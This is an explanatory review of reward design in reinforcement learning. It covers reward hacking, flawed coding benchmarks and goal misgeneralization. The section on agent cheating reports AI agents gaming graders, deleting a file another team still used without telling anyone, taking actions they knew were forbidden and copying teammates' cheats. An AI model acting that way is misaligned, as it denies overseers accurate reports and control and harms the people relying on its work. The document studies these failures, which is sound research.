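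In a study using the food-and-water gridworld, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions. They picked the one that led to better policies 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. Without the score, 55% of them did no better than chance.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave designers a harder problem, adjusting the eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Learners trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 20% of the time when the designers had worked without the score and 63% when they had used it. The two groups had only five and six designers, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The work was slow either way, averaging 50 adjustments without the score and 44 with it.

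The score is only as reliable as the ranking it is based on. In the gridworld study, the researchers produced the ranking from the task metric, so they already had a correct definition of success. If the ranked runs don't include a dangerous situation, a high score is no evidence that the reward function handles it correctly.

### Do people find goals easier?

Perhaps rewards are an unnatural way for people to say what they want. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) compared rewards with goals. A goal lists facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is at the door". They recruited 30 people online, most of whom had never taken an AI course. Fifteen watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger, and wrote a goal and a reward for each. The other 15 saw a goal or reward and chose which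 of three videos matched it.

Rani and colleagues expected goals to be easier to write correctly, but in the main study people did much better with rewards. Two smaller follow-up studies found little or no difference:

| Study | Specifications of each type | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos also showed when facts stopped being true | 15 | 73% | 67% |
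| Suitcase task only, with rewards for facts instead of actions | 15 | 67% | 67% |

The most common mistake with goals was including intermediate steps. People listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" as part of the goal even though the robot had put it down by the end, which made the goal impossible. They were describing a procedure in a format that allowed only a final state. A temporal formula can describe such a sequence, but the study did not test formulas.

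In the prediction task, people chose the right video 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. But writing rewards took an average of 149 seconds, compared with 82 for goals, and 87% of the people who wrote both found goals easier.

The results are encouraging for rewards, but the test was lenient. A reward counted as correct if the behavior in the video was optimal, even if other behaviors were equally good, so a reward of 0 everywhere would count as correct. Excluding rewards that allowed other behaviors lowers the main study's figure for rewards from 47% to 38%, which is still higher than the figure for goals.

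The tasks also had no randomness, and the robot could not get stuck in loops. Participants therefore had far fewer chances to make the accumulation errors that Booth and colleagues found, so the study doesn't show that non-experts write rewards as well as experts do.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

If designers often make mistakes, a learner might do better not to take their rewards literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests her reward on maps of grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava. She never thought of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it, and a robot that follows the reward literally may drive into the lava.

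Their method assumes that Alice chose a reward that works well in the environment she had in mind. Let r* be the reward she really wants and r̃ the proxy she wrote. The probability that she would write r̃ is

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\text{return under } r^* \text{ when the robot follows } \tilde r\right]\right)$$

where the expected return is for the training environment and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the proxy to a probability for each possible true reward. The training maps contained no lava, so a reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behavior there. Alice's proxy gives the robot no reason to favor either.

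Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for each step. A route through lava takes four steps and a detour takes eight. The robot considers it equally likely that crossing the lava adds no penalty or a penalty of 6. The lava route then returns either −4 or −10, for an average of −7, while the detour returns −8. A robot that maximizes the average would drive through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot cautious by having it compare the worst cases, −10 and −8, so it takes the detour.

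In simulations, this robot reliably avoided lava when it had a sensor for each type of terrain. It also avoided lava when it had only raw measurements and Alice's reward was a simple function of them. It did less well when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target. In that case, the robot had to infer Alice's reward from behavior planned on those labels, which are not a simple function of the raw measurements.

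A cautious robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it could ask Alice about such cases. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it has to consider what other rewards Alice might have written and how the robot would behave under them.

The study by Booth and colleagues partly supports inverse reward design. Eleven participants wrote rewards that worked when food and water were close together but not when they were far apart, which is the kind of error the method is meant to handle. But five wrote rewards that failed even in the easier case. A robot that assumed their rewards worked well there could conclude that they wanted it to drink all day. A follow-up paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), makes the same assumption. A better model of designers would include their tendency to judge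 states one at a time.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can also write the code for reward functions, as Eureka did for the four-legged robot. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a model writes a reward, a learner trains on it, and the model revises the code after seeing the results. This automates trial and error, so it can overfit a reward to one algorithm, as a person can. Many such systems also revise the reward to improve a task metric that somebody has to supply. The Gran Turismo researchers didn't use such a metric during the search because defining success can be as hard as designing a reward.

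An LLM's individual attempts at writing a reward function are unreliable. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, built a system that generates reward functions from written descriptions of a machine and its objective. The average reward function it produced failed, so they had to run it several times to find good ones. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) identifies several types of failure, including code based on a misreading of the environment's variables and, less often, shaping that is too weak.

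*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) examines whether rewards written by a language model capture instructions about how to do a task. The paper uses GPT-4o, an older model, to write two types of reward. A flat reward depends only on the current state and action. In a hierarchical reward, one part scores the choice of the next subtask, given the previous one, and the other scores each movement, given the current subtask.

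In one test, a robot had to move apples and eggs to a sink, alternating between them and avoiding a stool on its way to pick up or deliver an egg. As in the example of the two rooms and two songs, a flat reward cannot express the alternation, because the state doesn't record what the robot delivered last. The flat rewards also applied the stool penalty only when the robot picked up or put down an egg, so the robot had no reason to avoid the stool on the way. On average, it did worse at avoiding the stool than a robot whose reward left the stool out.

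Qian and colleagues discarded rewards that prevented the robot from finishing its task. They then measured how many of the remaining policies fully met the instructions:

| Task | Flat rewards | Hierarchical rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver rescue supplies one type at a time and avoid hazards while carrying them | 13% | 69% |
| Alternate apples and eggs and avoid the stool | 0% | 63% |
| Chop salad ingredients in a set order | 10% | 93% |

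The salad result is the most informative because a flat reward can express the chopping order, but only one of the flat rewards did so correctly. This was difficult because the code had to determine from coordinates which ingredient the robot was chopping. People who watched videos of the robots rated how well the robots followed the instructions at 4.5 out of 5 for hierarchical rewards and 1.7 for flat ones. The comparison is slightly biased toward hierarchical rewards because their prompts separated instructions about subtasks from those about movements.

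The stool error resembles the human one because the code scored a single moment, although the instruction was about a whole trip. A newer language model might avoid that mistake and write the chopping order correctly, but a flat reward for alternating apples and eggs would still need a richer state.

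## What learners do with a flawed objective

One participant in the food-and-water study wrote a reward function whose best policy was to drink forever. Early in training, a learner would move more or less at random and might sometimes eat. With more training, it would stay at the water, getting more reward and never eating. Researchers call this reward hacking. The learner scores higher on the proxy, the reward or score that stands in for what the designer wants, but worse on the true reward, which would measure the task correctly.

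### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. A proxy R̃ and a true reward R are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

$$V_{\tilde R}^{\pi'} > V_{\tilde R}^{\pi} \quad \text{and} \quad V_{R}^{\pi'} < V_{R}^{\pi}$$

Suppose the proxy reward function ranks policy π′ above π, and the true reward function ranks π above π′. A learner that changes from π to π′ then improves by the proxy and gets worse at the task. The two functions are unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. They can still differ, because one may give equal values to policies to which the other gives different values.

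Suppose Alice wants a robot to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to her. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and Alice's true reward form a hackable pair, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the value to Alice from 2 to 1. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no switch between two fixed choices of rooms raises the proxy reward while lowering the value to Alice.

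A proxy can also go wrong because it leaves out how much each room matters. A reward of 1 per room is safe if Alice values the rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2, because any two rooms are worth more to her than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning only the kitchen.

### Why random policies matter

These safe cases depend on the robot following a fixed list of rooms. Consider again the proxy that rewards only the attic, and suppose at first that the robot has just three policies, the first three in this table:

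| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean all three rooms | 3 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 |
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin, then clean everything or nothing | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With the first three policies, the pair is unhackable because the only way to raise the proxy is to start cleaning all three rooms, which is also best for Alice. Adding the coin toss makes the pair hackable. A robot that switches from the second policy to the coin toss raises the proxy from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true value from 2 to 1.5. This is possible because the proxy gives the second and third policies the same value, although Alice cares a great deal about the difference between them.

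Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in every environment. If a learner can use any stochastic policy, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The reason is that value is a sum of rewards weighted by a policy's discounted visit counts. If a small change in policy shifts the visit counts by d, it changes the proxy's value by R̃·d and the true value by R·d. Treat each reward function as an arrow, keeping only the part that a change of policy can affect, and let θ be the angle between the two arrows. Alice's problem is the shift

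$$d = \frac{\tilde R}{|\tilde R|} - \frac{R}{|R|}$$

which changes the proxy's value in proportion to 1 − cos θ and the true value in proportion to −(1 − cos θ). Unless the arrows point in exactly the same direction, the first rises and the second falls. A policy that gives every action some probability can always move a little way in this direction.

Even the proxy that leaves out only the kitchen fails this test. A robot might clean each room on some days and not on others. If it cleans the attic and bedroom one percentage point more often each, and the kitchen three points less often, the proxy's value rises by 0.02 and the true value falls by 0.01.

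The theorem still holds for the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best, so considering only good policies doesn't help. It also holds for the set of all policies that are almost deterministic, but not for a finite list of policies. If the policies on such a list don't all behave the same way, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor constant. Alice would still have to find such a proxy, and the attic example shows that an obvious simplification may not be one.

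Calling a reward hackable means that a harmful change exists, which is a much weaker claim than saying that a learner will make it. The definition also counts harmless disagreements. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change, which would score badly on a dishwashing reward and very well on a broader one. That policy makes the two rewards hackable, but it is no reason to worry about using the dishwashing reward.

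*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard "clearly too restrictive" for this reason. It argues that a definition should separate reasonable proxies from reward functions with no real connection to the task, and should set a level of true reward below which the result counts as hacking. Merely falling short of the best policy would not count.

The theorem is still a reason to be wary of unlimited optimization. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to restrict either the policies a learner can use or how hard it optimizes. They suggest using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting and then checking the policy itself before release.

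### Small errors in a learned reward

Designers who learn a reward function from data usually check it by measuring its average error on similar data. A low figure can be misleading. Suppose a household robot chooses at each step to tidy, rest or push clutter under the sofa:

| Action | True reward | Learned reward | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Rest | 0 | 0 | 39.9% |
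| Push clutter under the sofa | −4 | 2 | 0.1% |

The learned reward is right on 999 steps out of 1,000 and wrong by 6 on the other, so its average error is 0.006. But the best policy under the learned reward is to push clutter under the sofa at every step. With γ = 0.9, that policy has a true value of −40, compared with 10 for tidying. Its regret, here meaning the true value lost compared with the best policy, is 50, the largest possible in this example.

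The measured error was accurate for the data, but training then changed how often each action occurs. An action that made up 0.1% of steps now makes up all of them, so the average error on the robot's new behavior is 6. Statisticians call this distribution shift. In most applications of machine learning, the shift comes from outside the learner, but here the learner causes it by choosing actions that the learned reward overrates.

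Collecting similar data won't necessarily reveal the problem. If the robot in the data had hidden clutter on one step in a million, the average error would be 0.000006 and the regret would still be 50. Fluri and colleagues (2025) proved more generally in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that, for any fixed level of average error, some data distributions allow a reward with that error to produce a policy with high regret.

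They also proved that the reverse order works. If the distribution is fixed first and covers every possible step, a low enough average error does guarantee low regret. A simple version is easy to derive. Let ε be the average error and p the share of the data taken up by the rarest step. No step can then have an error above ε/p, so no policy's value can be off by more than ε/(p(1 − γ)). In the worst case, the learned reward undervalues the best policy by that much and overvalues the chosen one by the same amount, which gives

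$$\text{regret} \;\leq\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{p\,(1-\gamma)}$$

In the table, p is 0.001. To guarantee a regret of at most 1, the average error would have to be below 0.00005, which is 120 times smaller than it is. A language model can produce so many answers that most never appear in any dataset, so p is close to zero and the guarantee has little practical use for language models.

### Boats, traffic and epidemics

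Researchers had seen learners exploit flawed rewards long before they had a theory of it. Skalse and colleagues recount an example that Clark and Amodei described for OpenAI in 2016, in which the boat in a racing game went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. This one case left open how often learners exploit flawed rewards and whether better learners are more prone to do so.

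Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied both questions in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four simulated environments: highway traffic with some self-driving cars, an epidemic modelled on Austin, Texas, insulin treatment for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies, trained learners of different sizes on each, and scored them by the reward they had defined as true.

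| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Health given too little weight | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
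| Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Medical risk in place of total cost | Yes | No |

One traffic simulation used the average speed of all cars as a substitute for short commutes. Small neural networks learned to merge a self-driving car onto the highway, which slowed the cars already there. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and never let it merge. This scores well even though the car's passengers never get home. For example, suppose 20 cars travel at 30 meters per second when nobody merges. If merging slows them to 27 and the new car travels at 20, the average over all 21 cars is about 26.7. If the new car stays still, the average is about 28.6.

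The larger networks in the epidemic simulation imposed restrictions earlier, while few people were visibly ill. This policy kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, so it did well on health and the economy. But Pan and colleagues argue that people might not accept the restrictions if they saw no sign of an emergency.

In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size, and the learner's behavior usually changed at the same point. A designer who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning. More training could also lower the true reward. With the Riverraid proxy that undervalued smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell, even though making the network larger had not lowered it.

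The proxies were not obviously bad. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward across runs of trained learners, and found it was positive in every environment except the one where the proxy replaced commuting time with speed. The correlation was lower after training than near the beginning, as one would expect if learners move toward situations where the proxy is less reliable.

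How serious these results are depends on the true reward that Pan and colleagues chose. In the insulin simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, so treatment cost more overall. A patient with good insurance might consider that an improvement. The traffic result is harder to defend as an improvement under any reasonable view of what commuters want.

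They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each one's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Every detector did poorly in at least one environment, where it had less than a 60% chance of giving a randomly chosen bad policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one, compared with 50% for guessing.

Pan and colleagues predicted that, without countermeasures, reward hacking would become more pronounced as models grew. Later evidence from language models is mixed, partly because developers did take countermeasures.

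### Instructions, environments and graders

A language-model agent usually gets its task as an instruction in ordinary language, an environment such as a folder of code, and a grader (the program, test suite or model that scores the result). Each of these conveys part of the task, and they can conflict. If the instruction is to fix a bug but the tests also check for an unrelated feature, an agent that does exactly what it was told gets no credit.

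SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of coding agents, contained many such disagreements. It consists of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. An agent reads an issue and changes the code without seeing the tests that grade its work. One group of tests fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Another checks that the rest of the program still works. Experienced engineers had already screened 1,699 problems to choose these 500, with three people reviewing each problem.

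*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that o3, one of OpenAI's older models, did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. About 35.5% of the problems had tests that required a particular way of writing the solution, and 18.8% had tests for something the instruction didn't mention.

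In one case, the tests imported a function called get_annotation. The instruction never mentioned that name, so an agent that solved the problem with a differently named function failed. In another, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests checked all three even though the instruction described only one.

The audit covered problems that a strong model found difficult, so the benchmark as a whole has a lower rate of flaws. But the flawed problems in the audit alone make up about 16% of the 500, which is enough to distort comparisons between models that score around 80%.

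High scores had become doubtful too. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the instruction never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. Remembering the answer raised its score but would not help a user with a new bug.

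OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which it later audited too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public problems are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some problems had overly strict tests, incomplete instructions or instructions that pointed toward the wrong behavior. Others had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers considered thin tests the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while OpenAI's automated review put the figure at 4.1%.

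The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the problems are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through tests that check too little, lucky guesses or memorized solutions.

OpenAI traces many of these faults to the benchmarks' origins. Programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change while discussing it with colleagues who knew what they meant. The tests were not meant to define the task for someone outside that conversation.

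### Would a maintainer merge it?

Passing tests is only a stand-in for what a software project needs. A change also has to be readable, follow the project's conventions and leave other parts of the program intact. In an open-source project, maintainers decide whether to merge a change into the code.

METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 changes written by AI, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each change. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, some for poor style and others because they broke something else or did not fix the problem.

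When METR showed the maintainers changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. The estimate of one half already allows for this inconsistency. METR also notes that the agents had a single attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work, and that the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study is therefore better evidence about the tests than about what agents can do today.

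In a small check of changes that had failed the tests, METR's maintainers found only one issue out of 27 where the tests had rejected a valid change. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit may arise because OpenAI selected problems that a model kept failing and asked whether a solution worked, while METR's maintainers asked whether they would accept it. A change that works but fails an overly strict test may also be too untidy to merge.

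Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark called FrontierCode. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, present it as the first to measure whether a maintainer would merge a change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it combines hidden tests with criteria that maintainers wrote, covering correct behavior, damage to other features, style and the project's conventions.

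Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, has reference solutions that change 67% more files on average than the previous version's, and its criteria put more weight on thoroughness and design. Each change gets a weighted score, but a change that fails any "blocking" criterion gets 0. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%.

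A blocking criterion gives one requirement priority over the others within a single attempt, so good style cannot make up for a security hole. The priority weakens when scores are averaged over many attempts. An agent that writes perfect code nine times out of ten and opens a security hole the tenth time averages 90%. Another that never opens a hole but always loses 20% for poor style averages 80%. A team that cares about security above all would choose the second agent.

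### How often agents cheat

The faults described so far are in graders, and they can affect an agent that is trying to do the job properly. Agents also sometimes pass a task's checks in ways that plainly violate its purpose.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

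Gray Swan counts tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. This freed the space as instructed, but anyone giving a colleague the same instruction would expect them to check first.

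Models with the same average cheating rate across scenarios can behave very differently. A model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others has a rate of 4%, and so does a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. A company that plans to use the first model needs to know which scenario it cheats in.

Other tests give different figures because they use different tasks and count different things. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, examined cybersecurity exercises and counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the rates for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI used a language model to read the runs and regards its figures as lower limits, since this monitor may have missed some cases.

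Warning models against cheating can reduce it without eliminating it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the instruction. Without any warning, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. The strictest version listed forbidden behavior and said that cheating would mean automatic failure. Across the versions, the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest version, and in four the warnings made cheating more common.

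Agents that work in groups can also pick up reward hacking from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it went on to cheat.

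All these studies need a separate grader to decide what counts as cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors and language-model judges can both be unreliable. Efroni instead builds known loopholes into the tasks, so that software can automatically record whether an agent used one. This method reliably counts the use of those loopholes but can't count the use of loopholes that nobody has thought of.

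### When the grader checks a proof

Faking a pass is almost impossible in formal mathematics, where a proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs written in a formal language. The program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. This makes it sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a statement that doesn't follow. Users still have to trust a small part of the program, which many people have examined, and make sure that the proof doesn't assume extra axioms.

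A test suite checks a program on only some inputs, whereas a proof covers every case. A learner rewarded for an accepted proof has therefore proved exactly the statement it was given, and the only remaining question is whether that statement is the right one.

It may not be. The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose Alice writes it as follows:

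$$\forall n \;\, \exists p : \; p \text{ and } p+2 \text{ are both prime}$$

This statement is true for a trivial reason, because p = 3 works for every n. A learner could prove it in a line or two and earn the full reward. Alice meant to write

$$\forall n \;\, \exists p > n : \; p \text{ and } p+2 \text{ are both prime}$$

which requires ever larger pairs. Lean's conventions can also mislead newcomers. It defines subtraction of natural numbers so that 3 − 5 is 0, and a formula that looks familiar may therefore say something unexpected.

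Errors like these are easier to manage than flaws in a test suite. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, and mathematicians can check it before any learner starts. If they find no mistake, they don't have to inspect the learner's methods to know the result is correct.

The same approach works for software when someone can state formally what a program should do. A sorting program must return the items in order, and they must be the same items it received. Without the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the specification. Nobody has a formal statement of "a change this maintainer would merge", so graders still have to rely on tests and judgment for most programming tasks.

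### Better graders and more capable models

Many engineers would regard reward hacking as a temporary problem, and good evidence supports them. OpenAI used AI agents to find flaws in SWE-Bench Pro that were impractical to find by hand. The models with the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests are recent and highly capable, which suggests that capability alone does not produce cheating. According to the Chinese report on its findings, AISI also thinks that a model's tendency to cheat depends largely on how its developer trained it. Gray Swan's three figures for Google's models fit that view, since they differ by a factor of almost eight.

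A grader has to improve along with the learner it scores. Suppose a test suite accepts a wrong solution once in 1,000 attempts. Someone who makes one attempt will probably not notice. A learner that makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong solution accepted, and training then makes that kind of solution more likely.

Harder tasks also make cheating more rewarding relative to honest work. Let h be the chance that an honest attempt passes and c the chance that a cheating attempt does. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, training favors cheating whenever c is greater than h. On an easy task where h is 0.9, training still favors honest work if the grader passes 5% of cheating attempts. On a task where h is 0.02, the same grader rewards cheating two and a half times as often as honest work. More capable models have a higher h, but developers respond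 by setting harder tasks, as Cognition did with FrontierCode 2.0.

A penalty for detected cheating can reverse this. With a penalty of 1 for each detected cheat, cheating on the hard task earns 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9 on average, and honest work is better again. But the detector must then be accurate on honest work too. If it wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts, and those attempts would all have failed anyway, honest work averages 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03, and a learner that can decline the task does better by submitting nothing. Similarly, a large collision penalty in a driving reward can teach the car to stay parked.

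More capable models should also be better at working out what people mean. A good language model can infer that Alice wants a clean kitchen even if she mentions only the attic. But a model that understands the intention may still not follow it. The Decoder reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions in its reasoning and then took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules and made exceptions for itself. AISI warns that more capable models could find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and do more damage, so the consequences could grow even if models cheated no more often. Training on tasks that models can cheat on may also affect their behavior elsewhere.

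Disagreement about the task also limits how much better graders can help. In METR's study, maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted. A grader that perfectly predicted one maintainer's decisions could still reject work that another would merge, so the project has to decide whose judgment to use before anyone can measure the grader's errors.

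## When training leaves the intended goal undetermined

Most of the failures described so far began with a mistake in a reward or a grader. But Bob can also learn to do the wrong thing from a correct reward, because he learns only from the situations that come up in training. If two goals earn the same reward in all of those situations, the reward does not distinguish between them. Which goal Bob learns then depends partly on his biases, such as which features his network picks up most easily, and partly on chance. Alice may find out which goal he learned only when he reaches a situation where the two require different actions.

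Researchers call this problem goal misgeneralization. The learner remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Unlike a learner that hacks its reward, it scores badly on the reward itself. The problem also differs from the earlier cases in which no single reward suits two environments, because here the same reward is correct in both.

### A coin at the end of every level

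CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

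In *CoinRun*'s training levels, getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned exactly the same reward. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that the coin had little influence on an agent trained this way. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, still got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. The trained agent's small advantage may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

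Varying the coin's position in training largely solves the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, their agents missed it much less often. In a later replication, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere.

So little variety may not always be enough. Suppose 2% of training levels have a randomly placed coin, and an agent that ignores coins still reaches the coin by accident in 55% of those levels. Compared with an agent that always gets the coin, it loses 45% of the reward on 2% of the levels, or 0.9% overall. Training for the highest average reward puts little pressure on an agent to correct such a small loss. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore examines training that minimizes the agent's worst shortfall from the best possible policy, which gives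 rare situations more weight. This made goal misgeneralization less common in the paper's experiments but did not eliminate it.

The amount of variety needed in training also depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze, always placing it within a region at the upper right. The agents relied on the cheese's location unless that region was quite large.

### What the agents learned

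Langosco and colleagues also examined what the CoinRun agent had learned to pursue instead of the coin. Their algorithm, PPO, trains a policy and a "critic", which estimates the value of each state. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. The policy had learned to go right rather than to stop at the wall that the critic had learned to value.

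In another maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward alone does not determine whether this was a mistake, because it would have been the same in training whether Alice cared about the color or the shape.

To distinguish pursuit of a wrong goal from simple incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a run τ:

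$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first is the probability of the run if the learner is pursuing some reward function R, and the second is its probability if the learner is following some rule d that need not serve any goal. η is the prior probability of R or d. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the first probability is higher on average than the second and the reward is low.

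In a test on scripted gridworld runs, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a run to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a run that mostly wandered at random. But the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and Marklund and colleagues note that the definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward.

Armstrong and colleagues tried asking a person for the information that training had left out. Their company's algorithm examined images from 50 test levels, without any rewards, and proposed two reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end. After a person answered once which was right and the agent trained further, it got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that maximized the average of the two functions without asking got it in 65.42%. The result comes from one game and a proprietary algorithm, but it shows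 how much a single answer can add when the algorithm proposes the right reward functions to choose from.

### Following the wrong partner

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe a case in an existing agent that they had not designed to fail. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed from run to run. It received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner sometimes visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

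When the agent was instead paired with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner too and did far worse than an agent acting at random. It could observe its past rewards, so it had the information to notice the mistake. But following the partner had always been a good way to find the correct order in training.

Training runs that are too short can also leave the goal undetermined. Shah and colleagues built a gridworld with rewards for apples, penalties for attacks by monsters, and shields that destroy monsters. Agents trained on 25-step runs almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step tests, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on 100-step runs had also trained without monsters around, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step runs.

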